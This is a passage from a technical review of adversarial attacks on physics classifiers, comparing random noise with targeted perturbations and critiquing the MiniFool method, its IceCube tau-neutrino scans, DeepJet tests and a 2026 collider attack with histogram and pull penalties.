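Image researchers identified the same gap between noise and attack years earlier. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to adversarial changes by a factor of √d, where d is the number of inputs. This is the same factor as the √D in the equal-weight case, but here it holds for any weights because the limit applies to the total length of the change rather than to each feature separately.

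Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a bound for a single input near a flat decision boundary. Let ε be the distance to the boundary, which is also the length of the shortest successful attack. Draw a random change uniformly from a ball of radius δ, at least as large as ε, in n dimensions. The probability that it crosses the boundary is at most

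½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

If the ball's radius is five times the length of the attack, this is 39% for 12 features, about 2 in a million for 600, and 3 × 10⁻²⁸ for the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour photograph. So the theorem guarantees little protection from noise for a classifier with a dozen inputs, but a great deal for one with hundreds.

Sutton and colleagues used four sets of images. For three of them, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. For the fourth, ImageNet, they used two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. For each correctly classified image, they found the shortest step along the gradient of the loss that changed the label. They then drew 2,000 random changes from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that step's length. The table gives their results for test images, which for the first three sets are medians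 over several pairs of classes.

| Images | Pixel values | Open to attack | Flipped by noise, 2 × attack | 5 × attack | 10 × attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
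| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

The last three columns count an image as flipped if even one of the 2,000 draws changed its label, so the chance per draw is far lower. For one picture of a cat, an attack that changed no pixel value by more than 0.19 (on a scale from 0 to 1) flipped the label. Noise ten times as long, which changed some values by more than 1, flipped it in only 83 of 2,000 draws. For a picture of an aeroplane, such noise flipped the label in 4 draws. Noise of the same length as the attack flipped at most 0.26% of the attackable test images in any CIFAR-10 task.

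These results also indicate how unevenly a real network weights its inputs. The attack changes each pixel value in proportion to the gradient, so the ratio of the change's L1 norm to its L2 norm equals the gradient's. The cat's attack has norms of 67.98 and 1.94, a ratio of 35, and the aeroplane's ratio is about the same. Equal weights on 3,072 inputs would give 55. The network therefore behaves as if it had about 1,200 equally important inputs, and in the linear approximation the worst corner of a box with N = 1 lies 35 standard deviations of the noise away along the gradient.

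### Where the linear argument stops

The theorem describes small amounts of noise well, but not large ones. For noise ten times as long as the attack, it puts the probability of flipping a CIFAR-10 image at no more than one in ten million per draw. Even over 2,000 draws, noise should flip at most 0.02% of the images, but it flipped about 41%. So the boundary cannot be a flat surface at the distance of the attack that Sutton and colleagues found.

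Part of the explanation may be that a shorter attack existed. The search followed only the gradient at the original image, and Sutton and colleagues note that the attack's length is an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. Noise of length 19.4 in 3,072 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.35 along any one direction. If the boundary were flat, it would have to lie 0.61 from the cat image, about a third of the attack's length, for noise to change the label in 4.15% of draws. For the aeroplane, a flat boundary at half the attack's length would explain the rate. A better search might well have found attacks that short.

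The other possible explanation is curvature. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived bounds for non-linear classifiers that depend on how strongly the decision boundary curves, and found that classifiers with limited curvature withstand random noise. A second-order approximation shows why curvature matters more for noise than for an attack:

Δz ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ pᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Averaged over independent noise, the first term vanishes and the second becomes ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ. Suppose that 600 features each have a gradient of 0.01 and a second derivative of 0.001, with no mixed terms. Noise moves the score by a standard deviation of 0.24 and also shifts its average by 0.3. The worst corner moves the score by about 6 even without this shift. Slight curvature in every direction can therefore increase the typical effect of noise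 by more than half while barely changing the attack.

Fawzi also studied a case between noise and attack, called semi-random, in which the attacker chooses the worst change within a randomly chosen subspace. For a linear score, the part of the weight vector inside a random subspace of m dimensions has a length of about √(m/D) · ‖w‖₂. With a squared-pull budget of D, the worst case is then about √m standard deviations of the noise instead of √D. An attacker who controls 24 random combinations of 600 features can therefore shift the score by 4.9 standard deviations, compared with 24.5 for one who controls all the features. This roughly indicates how much weaker an attack becomes when it can use only a few shifts shared across all the features, although real calibration shifts are not random directions and may line up with the weights better or worse.

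Physics data also differ from these images because many events lie close to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues showed that a gap must separate typical inputs from the boundary for noise to rarely flip decisions. In a model where the two classes touch, the probability of a flip stays above a fixed value however many dimensions there are. Particle classes overlap, so the top-quark network, with its AUC of 0.842, has to sort many events that could belong to either class, and ordinary noise will be enough to flip some of them. Noise and an attack can therefore both flip a physics classifier's decisions, and the fooling ratio alone does not show how many of the flips needed an attacker.

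### The control that every bounded attack needs

Physicists can separate the two by randomly smearing the same events, using the attack's uncertainties, and passing them through the same classifier. This needs no gradient and takes little compute, so they can repeat it many times and average the results. Flek and colleagues do not include this control in the method they describe for their collider classifiers.

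Suppose that events are spread evenly around the boundary, with 10 for every standard deviation of noise in the score. Smearing then flips about 8 events. With 12 equally weighted features and N = 1, the attack can flip events within about 3.5 standard deviations on either side of the boundary, a range that contains 69 events. If it tries to turn correct decisions into wrong ones, and half of the decisions in this range are correct, it flips about 35. Noise alone would account for roughly 8 of these flips, though not necessarily in the same events.

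Smearing and the attack have to be compared using the same measure. Smearing flips events in both directions, and these flips largely cancel in the signal efficiency, while an attack on signal events pushes them all the same way. The attack would therefore look far more damaging relative to noise when measured by signal efficiency than by the fooling ratio.

Random changes of "the same size" as the attack can mean two things when N is larger than 1. The first is Gaussian smearing with the nominal uncertainties, which shows what the assumed detector noise would do. The second keeps the size of every change the attack made but gives each a random sign, so the altered event stays inside the box, has exactly the same sum of squared pulls, and differs only in direction. For 12 equal weights and N = 3, the attack moves the score by 10.4 times the standard deviation of nominal noise. The comparison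 with random signs shows that a factor of 3 comes from the larger changes and a factor of 3.5 from their alignment. Without this second comparison, an attack in a wide box can seem to work because of the directions it chose when most of its effect comes from the size of the changes.

Smearing also makes the comparison less sensitive to a poor error model. If all the assumed uncertainties are too small by a factor of five, the noise and the worst case shrink together, and for a linear score their ratio stays the same. If they are wrong by different factors, as they were for jets and tracks, the ratio changes because some features count for too much. Where the correlations between errors are known, the random draws should follow them, since independent draws could understate or overstate the noise.

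If smearing flips nearly as many events as the attack, the attack has mainly found events that the detector could not have classified reliably anyway. If smearing flips far fewer, the attack's result depends on how the changes align, and independent measurement errors cannot explain it. Counting the result as a real uncertainty then requires naming a common cause that could align the changes, such as a calibration error.

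Smearing cannot replace the attack, however, because randomly smearing events in 600 features would almost never produce the most damaging combination of shifts. A physicist who relied on smearing could therefore mistake a fragile classifier for a robust one. Training on noisy inputs does not solve the problem either. When Sutton and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, the networks remained about as easy to attack, and strong noise made them considerably less accurate.

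## Finding the most plausible change that flips a decision: MiniFool

MiniFool, which Flek and colleagues released in November 2025, searches for the altered event with the lowest total of two penalties, one for every change to the event and one for leaving the classifier's decision as it was. It sets no limit on the changes in advance, whereas an attack confined to a box or an ellipsoid looks for the most damaging change within that limit.

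### Two costs for every event

For an event x⁰ with N features, the cost of an altered event x is

λ = (1/N) Σᵢ ((xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) / σᵢ)² + β · (f(x) − g)²

The first term is the mean squared pull. In the second, f is the score of the class that the network assigned to the original event, and g is a target score, normally 0. The published formula also puts a weight α on the first term, but only the ratio of the two weights affects where the minimum lies, so α is 1 here. The formula leaves the scores of the other classes free, so the decision can flip to any of them, although users can set targets for several classes if they want a particular one. Because the formula doesn't use the true label, MiniFool can attack the network's classification whether or not it is correct, and can run on real data.

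MiniFool searches for the minimum of λ with Adam, a standard optimiser that computes its gradient at each step and adjusts every feature to reduce λ. The size of each adjustment depends mostly on a chosen learning rate and only slightly on the size of the gradient.

Suppose β is 1 and the network is confident, with f close to 1. The unchanged event then has a loss of about 1. A complete flip reduces the second term to 0, leaving only the mean squared pull, so it lowers the loss if this is below 1. If the boundary is farther away, the loss is lowest for an event very similar to the original, and the classifier's decision doesn't change. MiniFool keeps β fixed, so some of its attacks fail, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack raises the weight on misclassification until it succeeds.

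Flek and colleagues test how close the decision on an event is to flipping by multiplying all the nominal uncertainties by a common factor s, the attack parameter, and repeating the search for many values of s. They take a flip at s ≤ 1 as a sign of a less robust decision, and a flip only at s far above 1 as a sign of a robust one.

An invented two-class network shows what such a scan measures. Its logit is a linear function of 12 equally weighted features and equals 3 for this event (a score of 0.95). Independent noise of the nominal size on each feature would give the logit a standard deviation of 0.5.

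| s | Score at the minimum | Mean squared pull | Change per feature, in nominal uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 2.3 |

The decision flips at s = 2.8, although the boundary is 1.7 nominal uncertainties away in each feature, so the s at which an event flips is not its distance from the boundary. The flipping value of s also depends on β. Multiplying the whole cost by s² shows that doubling s has the same effect as multiplying β by four, so an event that flips at s = 10 with β = 1 would flip at s = 5 with β = 4. The nominal point s = 1 therefore depends on the choice of the two weights as well as on the detector.

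### Dividing by the number of features

The first term is an average, so the break-even point for a full flip is a mean squared pull of about 1, however many features move. All of them can move by one standard deviation, or one can move by √N standard deviations while the rest stay fixed, which is 3.5 for 12 features and 24 for 600. If the cost function used the sum of the squared pulls, as a chi-squared test does, the reward for flipping would have to be N times larger for the formula to be equivalent.

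This makes values of s hard to compare between classifiers. Suppose the invented network had 600 features instead of 12, each with a smaller weight, so that noise still shifts the logit by 0.5. In both cases the boundary is six standard deviations of the noise away, and noise would push the event across it about once in a billion draws. But with 600 features the event flips at s = 0.4 instead of 2.8, since each feature has to move by only a quarter of its uncertainty. A flip below s = 1 therefore does not mean that detector noise could plausibly have flipped the event, because the attack aligns all the changes, as explained in the previous section.

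The search can also miss a flip that would lower the total loss. The second term uses the score rather than the logit, and a score close to 1 barely responds to small changes. At a score of 0.9998, the slope of this term with respect to the logit is about 600 times smaller than at the boundary. In a linear example with that starting score, plain gradient descent stays stuck near the original event until s is more than four times the value at which flipping gives the lower loss. Adam may escape, depending on the learning rate. In their 2026 collider paper, Flek and colleagues give this saturation as a reason for using a margin computed from the logit in their second attack. If a decision flips only at a large s in a MiniFool scan, the decision may be robust, or the search may have got stuck at smaller values.

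### Handwritten digits

The first test uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 pixels each. Flek and colleagues trained a simple network to more than 98% accuracy, set each pixel's nominal uncertainty equal to its value, and attacked at s = 0.2, which amounts to a 20% error. A blank pixel has no uncertainty under this rule and can't change, so the attack can fade or darken the ink but can't add a stroke. Pixels could leave the original range of grey values.

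The attack changed the network's label for one correctly recognised 9 to a 4, with a score of 93%. For another 9, which the network had taken for an 8 with almost 99% confidence, it changed the label to the correct 9, with a score of 83%. The attack corrected about 80% of the misclassified digits in this way, although it used no information about the right label and only lowered the score of the wrong one.

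The 80% rate is well above the 11% expected from picking one of the nine other digits at random. A fairer baseline is the share of misclassified digits whose true label was already in second place, which can be calculated from the network's scores without an attack. A network that mistakes a 9 for an 8 often has 9 as its second choice, and an attack that lowers the score of the first choice tends to promote the second.

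Flek and colleagues then scanned s for about 200 misclassified digits and 200 correctly classified ones. The average score of the predicted class fell much faster for the misclassified digits. This is partly expected, because wrong answers often start with lower scores and so have less room to drop. The scan adds information beyond the score only if wrong decisions are also more fragile than correct ones with the same score.

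### Seven tau-neutrino candidates

MiniFool grew out of a search for tau neutrinos from space with the IceCube telescope. When a tau neutrino strikes a nucleus, it can produce a shower of particles and a tau lepton, which travels about 50 metres per PeV (10¹⁵ electronvolts) of energy and usually ends in a second shower. At 200 TeV, a fifth of a PeV, the two showers are only about 10 metres apart, and the event looks much like the single shower of an electron neutrino. In *Observation of Seven Astrophysical Tau Neutrino Candidates with IceCube*, Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues (2024) used convolutional networks, which are designed for images, to tell the two kinds of event apart. They found seven candidates in 9.7 years of data and estimated a background of about 0.5 events, mostly other neutrinos from space. They ruled out the absence of such tau neutrinos at a significance of 5σ. An earlier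 search with two candidates had reached 2.8σ.

Flek and colleagues attacked the network that separates tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos, which are the most critical background. An s of 1 means the 10% error on lit pixels described earlier. One of the seven candidates flipped at s = 1 and, in the full scan, at even smaller values. The other six kept a score close to 1 until s reached about 10.

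To interpret this, Flek and colleagues ran the same scan on simulated events that had passed the final selection. Electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos typically flipped at s of about 1 or less, while real tau neutrinos typically flipped only at much larger values. The first candidate therefore behaved like typical background and the other six like signal. They consider this consistent with the expected background of 0.5 events and propose the scan as an independent check on such an analysis.

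The result is consistent with the expected background of 0.5 events, but almost any likely outcome would have been. The chance of at least one background event is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, and the chance of none is 61%, so zero or one fragile candidate would have agreed well with the estimate. Two would not have been alarming, since two or more background events occur 9% of the time. Only three or more, which has a 1.4% chance, would have cast real doubt on the estimate.

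The flip also does not show that the first candidate is background. The chance that it is depends on how often real tau neutrinos are fragile too. *Identifying Tau Neutrinos in IceCube*, a conference talk (Eller, 2024), gives the expected number of tau neutrinos as 6.4. If 5% of these flipped at s ≤ 1, along with all of the background, the expected counts would be 0.32 fragile tau neutrinos and 0.5 fragile background events, and a fragile candidate would have a 61% chance of being background. If 10% of tau neutrinos were fragile, the chance would be 44%. Without the scan, each candidate has only about a 7% chance of being background, so the scan changes the odds considerably but does not settle the question.

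The discovery does not depend on this one event. IceCube (2024) quotes Penn State physicist Doug Cowen as saying that background is highly unlikely to have produced all seven events. By a simple calculation, an expected background of exactly 0.5 events would produce seven or more about once in a million experiments, and six or more about once in 70,000.

### What else IceCube tried

Eller's talk, which predates the MiniFool paper, reports similar attacks on the same seven candidates. Pixel changes of about 3% were enough to reclassify one candidate as background, while the other six needed changes far above 10%. The talk is not independent confirmation, because Eller thanks three physicists who later co-wrote the MiniFool paper. The 3% figure is easier to interpret than a value of s because it gives the size of the changes directly.

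Eller also describes attacks from background to signal, the direction that matters more for a claimed discovery. The attack turned only one of 634 electron-neutrino events into a tau-neutrino candidate, even with changes of up to 10%. In the MiniFool scan, by contrast, electron neutrinos already misclassified as tau neutrinos were easy to change back to background. The few misclassified events apparently lie just inside the signal region, with most of the background far from it.

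The talk also includes random variations, the control recommended in the previous section. IceCube's physicists varied the light level of each sensor separately to imitate errors in sensor efficiency. They also varied whole bands of depth together to imitate errors in the optical properties of the ice, and whole strings of sensors together to imitate errors in the way ice crystals bend light. In all three cases, few events changed class, about as many as the background simulations predicted. These tests support the claim that seven tau-neutrino candidates are not an artefact of poor calibration more directly than the attack does, because they imitate faults that the telescope could really have.

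All these tests change how much light a sensor recorded but hardly change when it arrived. MiniFool can dim or brighten a time bin that already has a signal, but it can't move light into an empty bin beside it. According to Eller, the networks rely mostly on the overall shape of the light on each string and on the timing between strings. The double pulse that a tau neutrino can leave in a single sensor mattered little. When the physicists smoothed out the dip between the two peaks, the scores of an example event barely changed. If the network's classification depends mainly on timing, six candidates may have withstood the attack partly because it could hardly alter that timing. A scan that also shifted arrival times within their errors would be a harder test.

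Flek and colleagues say that experiments rule out uncertainties of around 100%, which correspond to s = 10. This is true of sensor calibration, but photon counts in faint pixels can be that uncertain. Even so, random fluctuations in those counts would have to form the right pattern across many pixels to have the same effect as the attack.

### What the p-values measure

Flek and colleagues also calculated how compatible an attack's changes to one simulated event were with the measurement errors. The network had misclassified the event, an electron neutrino, as a tau neutrino with a score of 0.9907. An attack at s = 0.1 lowered the score to 0.14. For each changed pixel, they computed a p-value, the probability that a Gaussian error would change it by at least as much. The smallest p-value was 2.8%, and the combined p-value for all changed pixels was 1.

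The attack and the p-values use different uncertainties. At s = 0.1, the cost function assumes an error of 1% of each pixel's amplitude, while the p-values assume the nominal 10%. A pixel with a p-value of 2.8% changed by 2.2 nominal standard deviations, or 22% of its amplitude, which is 22 times the uncertainty in the cost function. Such a change barely raises the cost, because the cost function squares this ratio for each pixel and averages over the 90,000 pixels in an event's three images. The square of 22 is 484, which adds only about 0.005 to the average.

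Measured against errors of 10%, the changes are small, and Flek and colleagues rightly call the largest one acceptable given the number of pixels. They combined the p-values using Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over all pixels and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution. If the changes were real noise of the nominal size, the combined p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A combined value of 1 is therefore as unusual as a value of 0, and means that nearly all the changes are much smaller than noise would make them. Likewise, the smallest p-value among 1,000 noisy pixels would typically be around 0.1%, not 2.8%.

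So the p-values support the claim that a very small change is enough to flip the decision on this event. As with a chi-squared test, they don't depend on the direction of the change. They were also calculated for a simulated event, so they don't measure how plausible the change to the first tau-neutrino candidate was.

### Six hundred inputs without error bars

The third test uses DeepJet, the network that the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider uses to identify jets from bottom quarks. Flek and colleagues trained it on 8 million simulated jets, validated it on 2 million more, and attacked another million. This is the stress test mentioned earlier, in which all of the more than 600 inputs share one arbitrary error scale.

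| Attack parameter s | AUC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.932 |
| 0.0002 | almost the same |
| 0.0003 | 0.887 |
| 1 | 0.752 |

Most of the damage occurs below s = 0.03. Flek and colleagues conclude that DeepJet is robust against changes smaller than 0.02% of the normalised inputs. But hardly any quantity in a jet is measured that precisely, so the same numbers could equally suggest that DeepJet is fragile. Neither reading is reliable while the scale of s is arbitrary. For the same reason, the value of 0.0003 at which DeepJet begins to fail can't be compared with the values of 1 or 10 in the IceCube scans, and it doesn't show that DeepJet is thousands of times more fragile than the neutrino network.

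Flek and colleagues also limited the search to ten iterations, because MiniFool can take up to a few seconds per event on an ordinary workstation, and at one second each a million jets would take 12 days. Ten Adam steps cannot move a feature much farther than ten times the learning rate, so the curve partly reflects the search settings.

This matters most for the AUC of 0.752 at s = 1, which the MiniFool paper describes as the limit of the degradation. At that setting, every input can move by its full normalised scale with little penalty. An attack that reversed most decisions would rank bottom-quark jets below the others and push the AUC under 0.5. The attack therefore failed to flip many jets, and more iterations might well have flipped them. It also corrects some of the network's mistakes, as it did with the digits, because it works against the predicted class. Both effects make the AUC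 understate the damage a determined attacker could do.

Flek and colleagues also allowed the search up to 1,000 iterations on a smaller sample of 200 jets, all of which the network had labelled as bottom-quark jets with at least 87% confidence. Half of these labels were correct and half were wrong. The wrong ones again flipped at smaller s. This is the best evidence in the paper that a scan adds information beyond the score, because the network was confident in both groups. The arbitrary scale doesn't undermine the comparison, since it was the same for both.

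A minimum score of 87% still allows a wide range. A score of 87% corresponds to a logit of 1.9, and 99% to 4.6. In the linear example above, that difference alone would raise the s at which the decision flips by a factor of about 1.6. If the correct jets had higher scores within the allowed range, they would flip later for that reason. Pairing each wrong jet with a correct one of the same score would remove this effect.

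Flek and colleagues suggest that the scan could make a selection purer by discarding fragile events. The obvious alternative is a higher threshold on the score, which needs no extra computation. To compare them, a physicist could set both cuts on simulated events so that they lose the same share of the signal, and then count how much background each one removes. The scan would be worth its computing time if it removed clearly more background.

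### The dispute over one-sided shifts

In their 2026 collider paper, Flek and colleagues object that MiniFool can shift a whole sample in one direction, which would be visible in the distributions of single features. All nine of them had also worked on MiniFool. Such shifts arise because nothing in the cost function links one event to the next, while events of the same class tend to have similar weak points. Top-quark pairs, for example, produce harder jets than W pairs, so lowering the jets' momenta is usually the easiest way to disguise a top-quark pair. If the attack does this to every event, the whole distribution shifts toward lower momenta, even though each change can lie within its error bar.

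The shift is easier to detect in a larger sample. For example, an attack could lower jets of about 60 GeV by 0.6 GeV each, half their assumed error of 1.2 GeV. If the jets come from a distribution with a spread of 40 GeV, the statistical error on the average is 0.4 GeV with 10,000 events, and the shift is easy to miss. With 100,000 events, the statistical error falls to 0.13 GeV, and the shift is almost five standard errors.

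A visible shift can still be plausible, because calibration errors are also one-sided. The 0.6 GeV shift is 1% of the jets' momentum, at the lower end of the 1% to 5% uncertainty that ATLAS allows for its jet energy scale. A physicist who saw this shift between simulation and data would probably attribute it to the energy scale. Similarly, in IceCube, a wrong assumption about the ice at one depth would dim or brighten that band in every event. An attack that forbids one-sided shifts therefore excludes some of the most ordinary detector faults.

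Still, this reply applies to common shifts in general, but not to everything MiniFool does. The attack would lower jet energies in events the network had labelled as top-quark pairs and raise them in events it had labelled as W pairs, which no single error in the energy scale can do.

The objection also does not apply to a scan of a single event. One tau-neutrino candidate has no distribution to distort, and the physicist wants to know only whether that event could have looked different. For a whole sample, one could separate the realistic part of the attack from the rest by averaging the pulls on each feature within each predicted class and comparing the averages with the shifts that known calibration errors would cause. If lowering the energy scale by 1% reproduced most of the loss in performance, the attack would have found an ordinary calibration problem. If the averages for the two classes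 pointed in opposite directions, a calibration error could not explain the loss.

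## Gradient ascent inside the error bars: three collider classifiers

MiniFool sets no fixed limit on a change and treats each event separately. In their 2026 collider paper, Flek and colleagues restore a hard limit and add a penalty that links the events. They want the attacked sample to pass the usual checks, so no feature may change by more than three standard deviations, the histogram of each feature must hardly change, and the changes must have no preferred direction. The correlations between features should also survive, but no term in the attack enforces this, so Flek and colleagues rely on the changes being small.

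### What the attack maximises

The attack uses projected gradient descent to look for the altered events x′ that maximise

L = J(x′, y) − λ₁ · χ²(x, x′) − λ₂ · ⟨z²⟩

where z is the pull on a feature and the angle brackets mean an average over all features and all events in a batch. Both weights λ are 0.5 in the first two of the three tasks.

J is the cross-entropy, which for two classes is −ln p, where p is the score the network gives to the true class. It is 0.05 for a confident correct decision (p = 0.95), 0.69 at the decision boundary (p = 0.5) and 2.3 for a clear mistake (p = 0.1). Unlike MiniFool's cost function, J uses the true label, so the attack turns right answers into wrong ones. The slope of J with respect to the logit has magnitude 1 − p, so it is largest for events the network already misclassifies. Pushing those events further lowers the AUC without changing any decisions.

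The second term compares the histogram of each feature before and after the attack. Ordinary bin counts have no useful gradient, so the attack uses soft counts, which change smoothly as an event's feature values change. Only this term makes the best change to one event depend on the changes to the others.

The third term is the mean squared pull, which Flek and colleagues call a Gaussian prior. They say it penalises coherent, one-sided shifts and favours changes spread symmetrically around zero.

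### A square has no sign

That claim does not follow from the formula. If four events have pulls of +1, +1, +1 and +1 on some feature, the mean square is 1. If the pulls are +1, −1, +1 and −1, it is also 1. In general,

⟨z²⟩ = ⟨z⟩² + variance of z

so a common shift costs exactly as much as a random scatter of the same size. A term that did what Flek and colleagues describe would average the pulls on each feature first and square afterwards, which gives 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. They do say, when they present the second version of their attack, that this penalty keeps the average pull in a batch close to zero, but the printed formula contains no such average. The code may differ from the formula.

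The best evidence against the claim is earlier work by Flek and colleagues. MiniFool's cost function contains the same mean squared pull, and the 2026 paper criticises MiniFool for allowing one-sided shifts.

A small calculation for a network whose logit depends equally on 12 features shows what the penalty does instead. Noise of the nominal size shifts this network's logit with a standard deviation of 0.5. The calculation omits the histogram term, averages J over the batch, and gives the search enough steps to reach the maximum.

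| Score of the true class | Pull on every feature | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.73 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.12 | 1.7 | 0.01 |

The penalty makes the shifts smaller, but every pull is still in the harmful direction. It also limits the attack far more than the box does. With the box alone, every event with a score below 0.994 would flip, while with the penalty only those below 0.82 do.

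So the histogram term has to prevent the one-sided shifts. How well it does so depends on the shape of the distribution and the size of the sample. Suppose a bin from 60 to 70 GeV holds 1,000 jets and the next one up holds 900. Lowering every jet by 1 GeV moves about 100 jets out of the first bin and about 90 into it. The count falls by only about 10, well within its statistical error of 32. The change would be larger where the distribution is steeper. The term would do little to limit an attack that computes the histograms from small batches.

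Mixing the classes weakens the term further. In the 2022 study by Stein and colleagues, a strong signed-gradient attack shifted the impact parameters of bottom-quark jets mostly towards negative values and those of light-quark and gluon jets mostly towards positive ones. In a single histogram of all jets, these shifts partly cancel. However, Flek and colleagues also show histograms for top-quark events alone, and these barely change.

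The attack can also get around the histogram term. The slope of J is only 0.05 for an event with a score of 0.95, so raising the jets of confident top-quark events barely reduces J. The attack can therefore lower the jets of events near the boundary and fill the gaps in the histogram with jets from confident ones. The average pull is then close to zero and the histograms match, although every event near the boundary has moved in the harmful direction. Flek and colleagues describe the changes they obtained as approximately Gaussian and symmetric, which is compatible with both this pattern and real noise, because a plot of the changes to one feature does not show which events moved which way.

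### Steps, damping and the box

Each iteration updates all features at once:

x′ ← Π[ x′ + α · e^(−z²/2) · sign(∇L) ]

Because only the sign of the gradient matters, the penalties can reverse a step but cannot shorten it. They have no effect on the first step, because no feature has changed yet and both penalties are at their minimum. Every feature of every event therefore moves in the direction that raises J.

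The exponential factor does shorten the steps. It is 0.61 at a pull of 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.01 at 3, so a feature moves more slowly as it approaches the edge of the box. This factor has no sign either, so it shortens steps back towards the original value as much as steps away from it. Finally, the projection Π clips each feature to within three standard deviations of its original value.

For the first two tasks, α is 0.04 and the attack takes 20 steps. Flek and colleagues don't state the unit of α, and the choice of unit makes a large difference. The table gives the largest pull the attack could reach, with every step in the same direction, for a 60 GeV jet (assumed error 1.2 GeV) and for a pseudorapidity of 0.5 (assumed error 0.0005). The last row uses the spreads of 40 GeV and 1 from the toy event in the first section.

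| Unit of α | Momentum | Pseudorapidity |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's standard deviation | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| GeV for momentum, none for pseudorapidity | 0.6 | 3, on the first step |
| The feature's spread over the dataset | 2.9 | 3, on the first step |

In the first case, the box of three standard deviations has no effect. In the other two, the first step would move the pseudorapidity by 80 standard deviations without the projection, and later steps may move it back and forth across the box. Anyone reproducing the attack needs to know which case applies.

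### The variant with a margin

The second version of the attack follows Carlini and Wagner. It minimises

Σ z² + c · f + λ₁ · χ² + λ₂ · ⟨z²⟩, with f = max(κ − s · logit, 0)

The squared pulls appear twice, as a sum and as an average. With 12 features, the average adds only λ₂/12 to the sum's weight, so it is practically redundant. A binary search sets the weight c, and the box still applies.

As in the original attack, the margin κ determines how far past the decision boundary an event must go. With κ = 1, the attack keeps lowering the original class's score until it reaches 0.27, and with κ = 2 until it reaches 0.12. According to Flek and colleagues, changing κ adjusts the fooling ratio, but larger values distort individual features more and make the attacked sample agree less well with the nominal one.

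The formula for f probably contains a misprint. Flek and colleagues define s as +1 for signal and −1 for background. If s is the true class and κ is 1, a signal event with a logit of 3 already has f = 0, so the attack doesn't change it. A signal event with a logit of −2 has f = 3, so the attack would correct the misclassification. The formula works as an attack only if s is the class the attacker wants. The code presumably uses it that way, since the variant did lower the network's performance.

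Flek and colleagues tried this variant only on the top-quark classifier. The signal efficiency fell by 0.028 ± 0.005, compared with 0.020 ± 0.005 for the first version, and the AUC fell by 0.020 ± 0.001, compared with 0.027 ± 0.001. The efficiency losses are consistent within statistical uncertainties, but the AUC losses differ by 0.007 ± 0.0014, or five standard errors, although the paper calls both differences consistent. A plausible cause is that the variant stops pushing an event once it is past the margin, while the cross-entropy keeps pushing events that are already misclassified, which lowers the AUC without changing any classifications.

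### Three classifiers under attack

Flek and colleagues generated all their events with the program Pythia and passed them through Delphes, a fast, simplified detector simulation. They used 80% of each dataset for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and repeated the training with different starting values and splits.

The top-quark classifier is a small, fully connected network. The classifier for quark and gluon jets is a graph network, which links each track to its nearest neighbours and combines information from these groups. The missing-energy classifier is a transformer, in which the representation of each track can depend on all the other tracks. The attack on the transformer uses smaller steps (α = 0.02) and only 15 of them.

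| Task | Parameters | Sample | Signal efficiency | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pair or W pair | 7,000 | 100,000 events | 0.600 → 0.580 | 0.842 → 0.815 |
| Quark or gluon jet | 100,000 | 50,000 jets | 0.794 → 0.781 | 0.704 → 0.692 |
| Missing energy above or below 60 GeV | 400,000 | 150,000 events | 0.490 → 0.480 | 0.668 → 0.658 |

The efficiencies are for background rejections of 87.6%, 49.1% and 74.7%, which Flek and colleagues took from simple cuts on the same events. The errors on the efficiency losses are between 0.003 and 0.005. They were calculated as if the nominal and attacked samples were independent, but both contain the same underlying events, so the true errors are probably smaller.

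Flek and colleagues report a fooling ratio of 2–3% for all three tasks, far below the 89% and 67.5% that Bechtle and colleagues reached without per-event error bars on two other classifiers. Because the attack uses the true labels, most of the flips should be from right to wrong. Flek and colleagues also found that most of the misclassified events were close to the decision threshold.

The AUC indicates how close the flipped events were to the threshold. Suppose the logits of top-quark and W events follow two bell curves of equal width. Curves that give an AUC of 0.842 also give a signal efficiency of 0.604 at the stated rejection, so the assumption fits the unattacked network well. The AUC of 0.815 after the attack then corresponds to moving every logit by 0.11 towards the wrong class. This shift flips correctly classified events with scores between 0.47 and 0.53, which make up 2.4% of the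 total, in the middle of the stated range. The estimate is approximate, because a uniform shift would lower the signal efficiency by more than the measured 0.020. For the other two tasks, the same calculation predicts that less than 1% of events flip, so the attack there may have moved events near the threshold more than the rest.

Random measurement error alone might flip events this close to the threshold, so the missing smearing test matters here. In the bell-curve picture, noise that moved the logit by a standard deviation of only 0.14 would flip 2.4% of top-quark and W events, as many as the attack. Other physicists do run smearing tests. For example, *From strange-quark tagging to fragmentation tagging with machine learning* (2024) describes a robustness check that gives the transverse momentum of every particle in a jet a random error of 5%.

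But the same noise would lower the AUC by only about 0.001, because it pushes events in both directions. Noise would have to shift the logit with a standard deviation of about 0.7 to lower the AUC by 0.027. So the drop in AUC is better evidence than the fooling ratio that the attack did more than noise would.

### Were the simple cuts immune?

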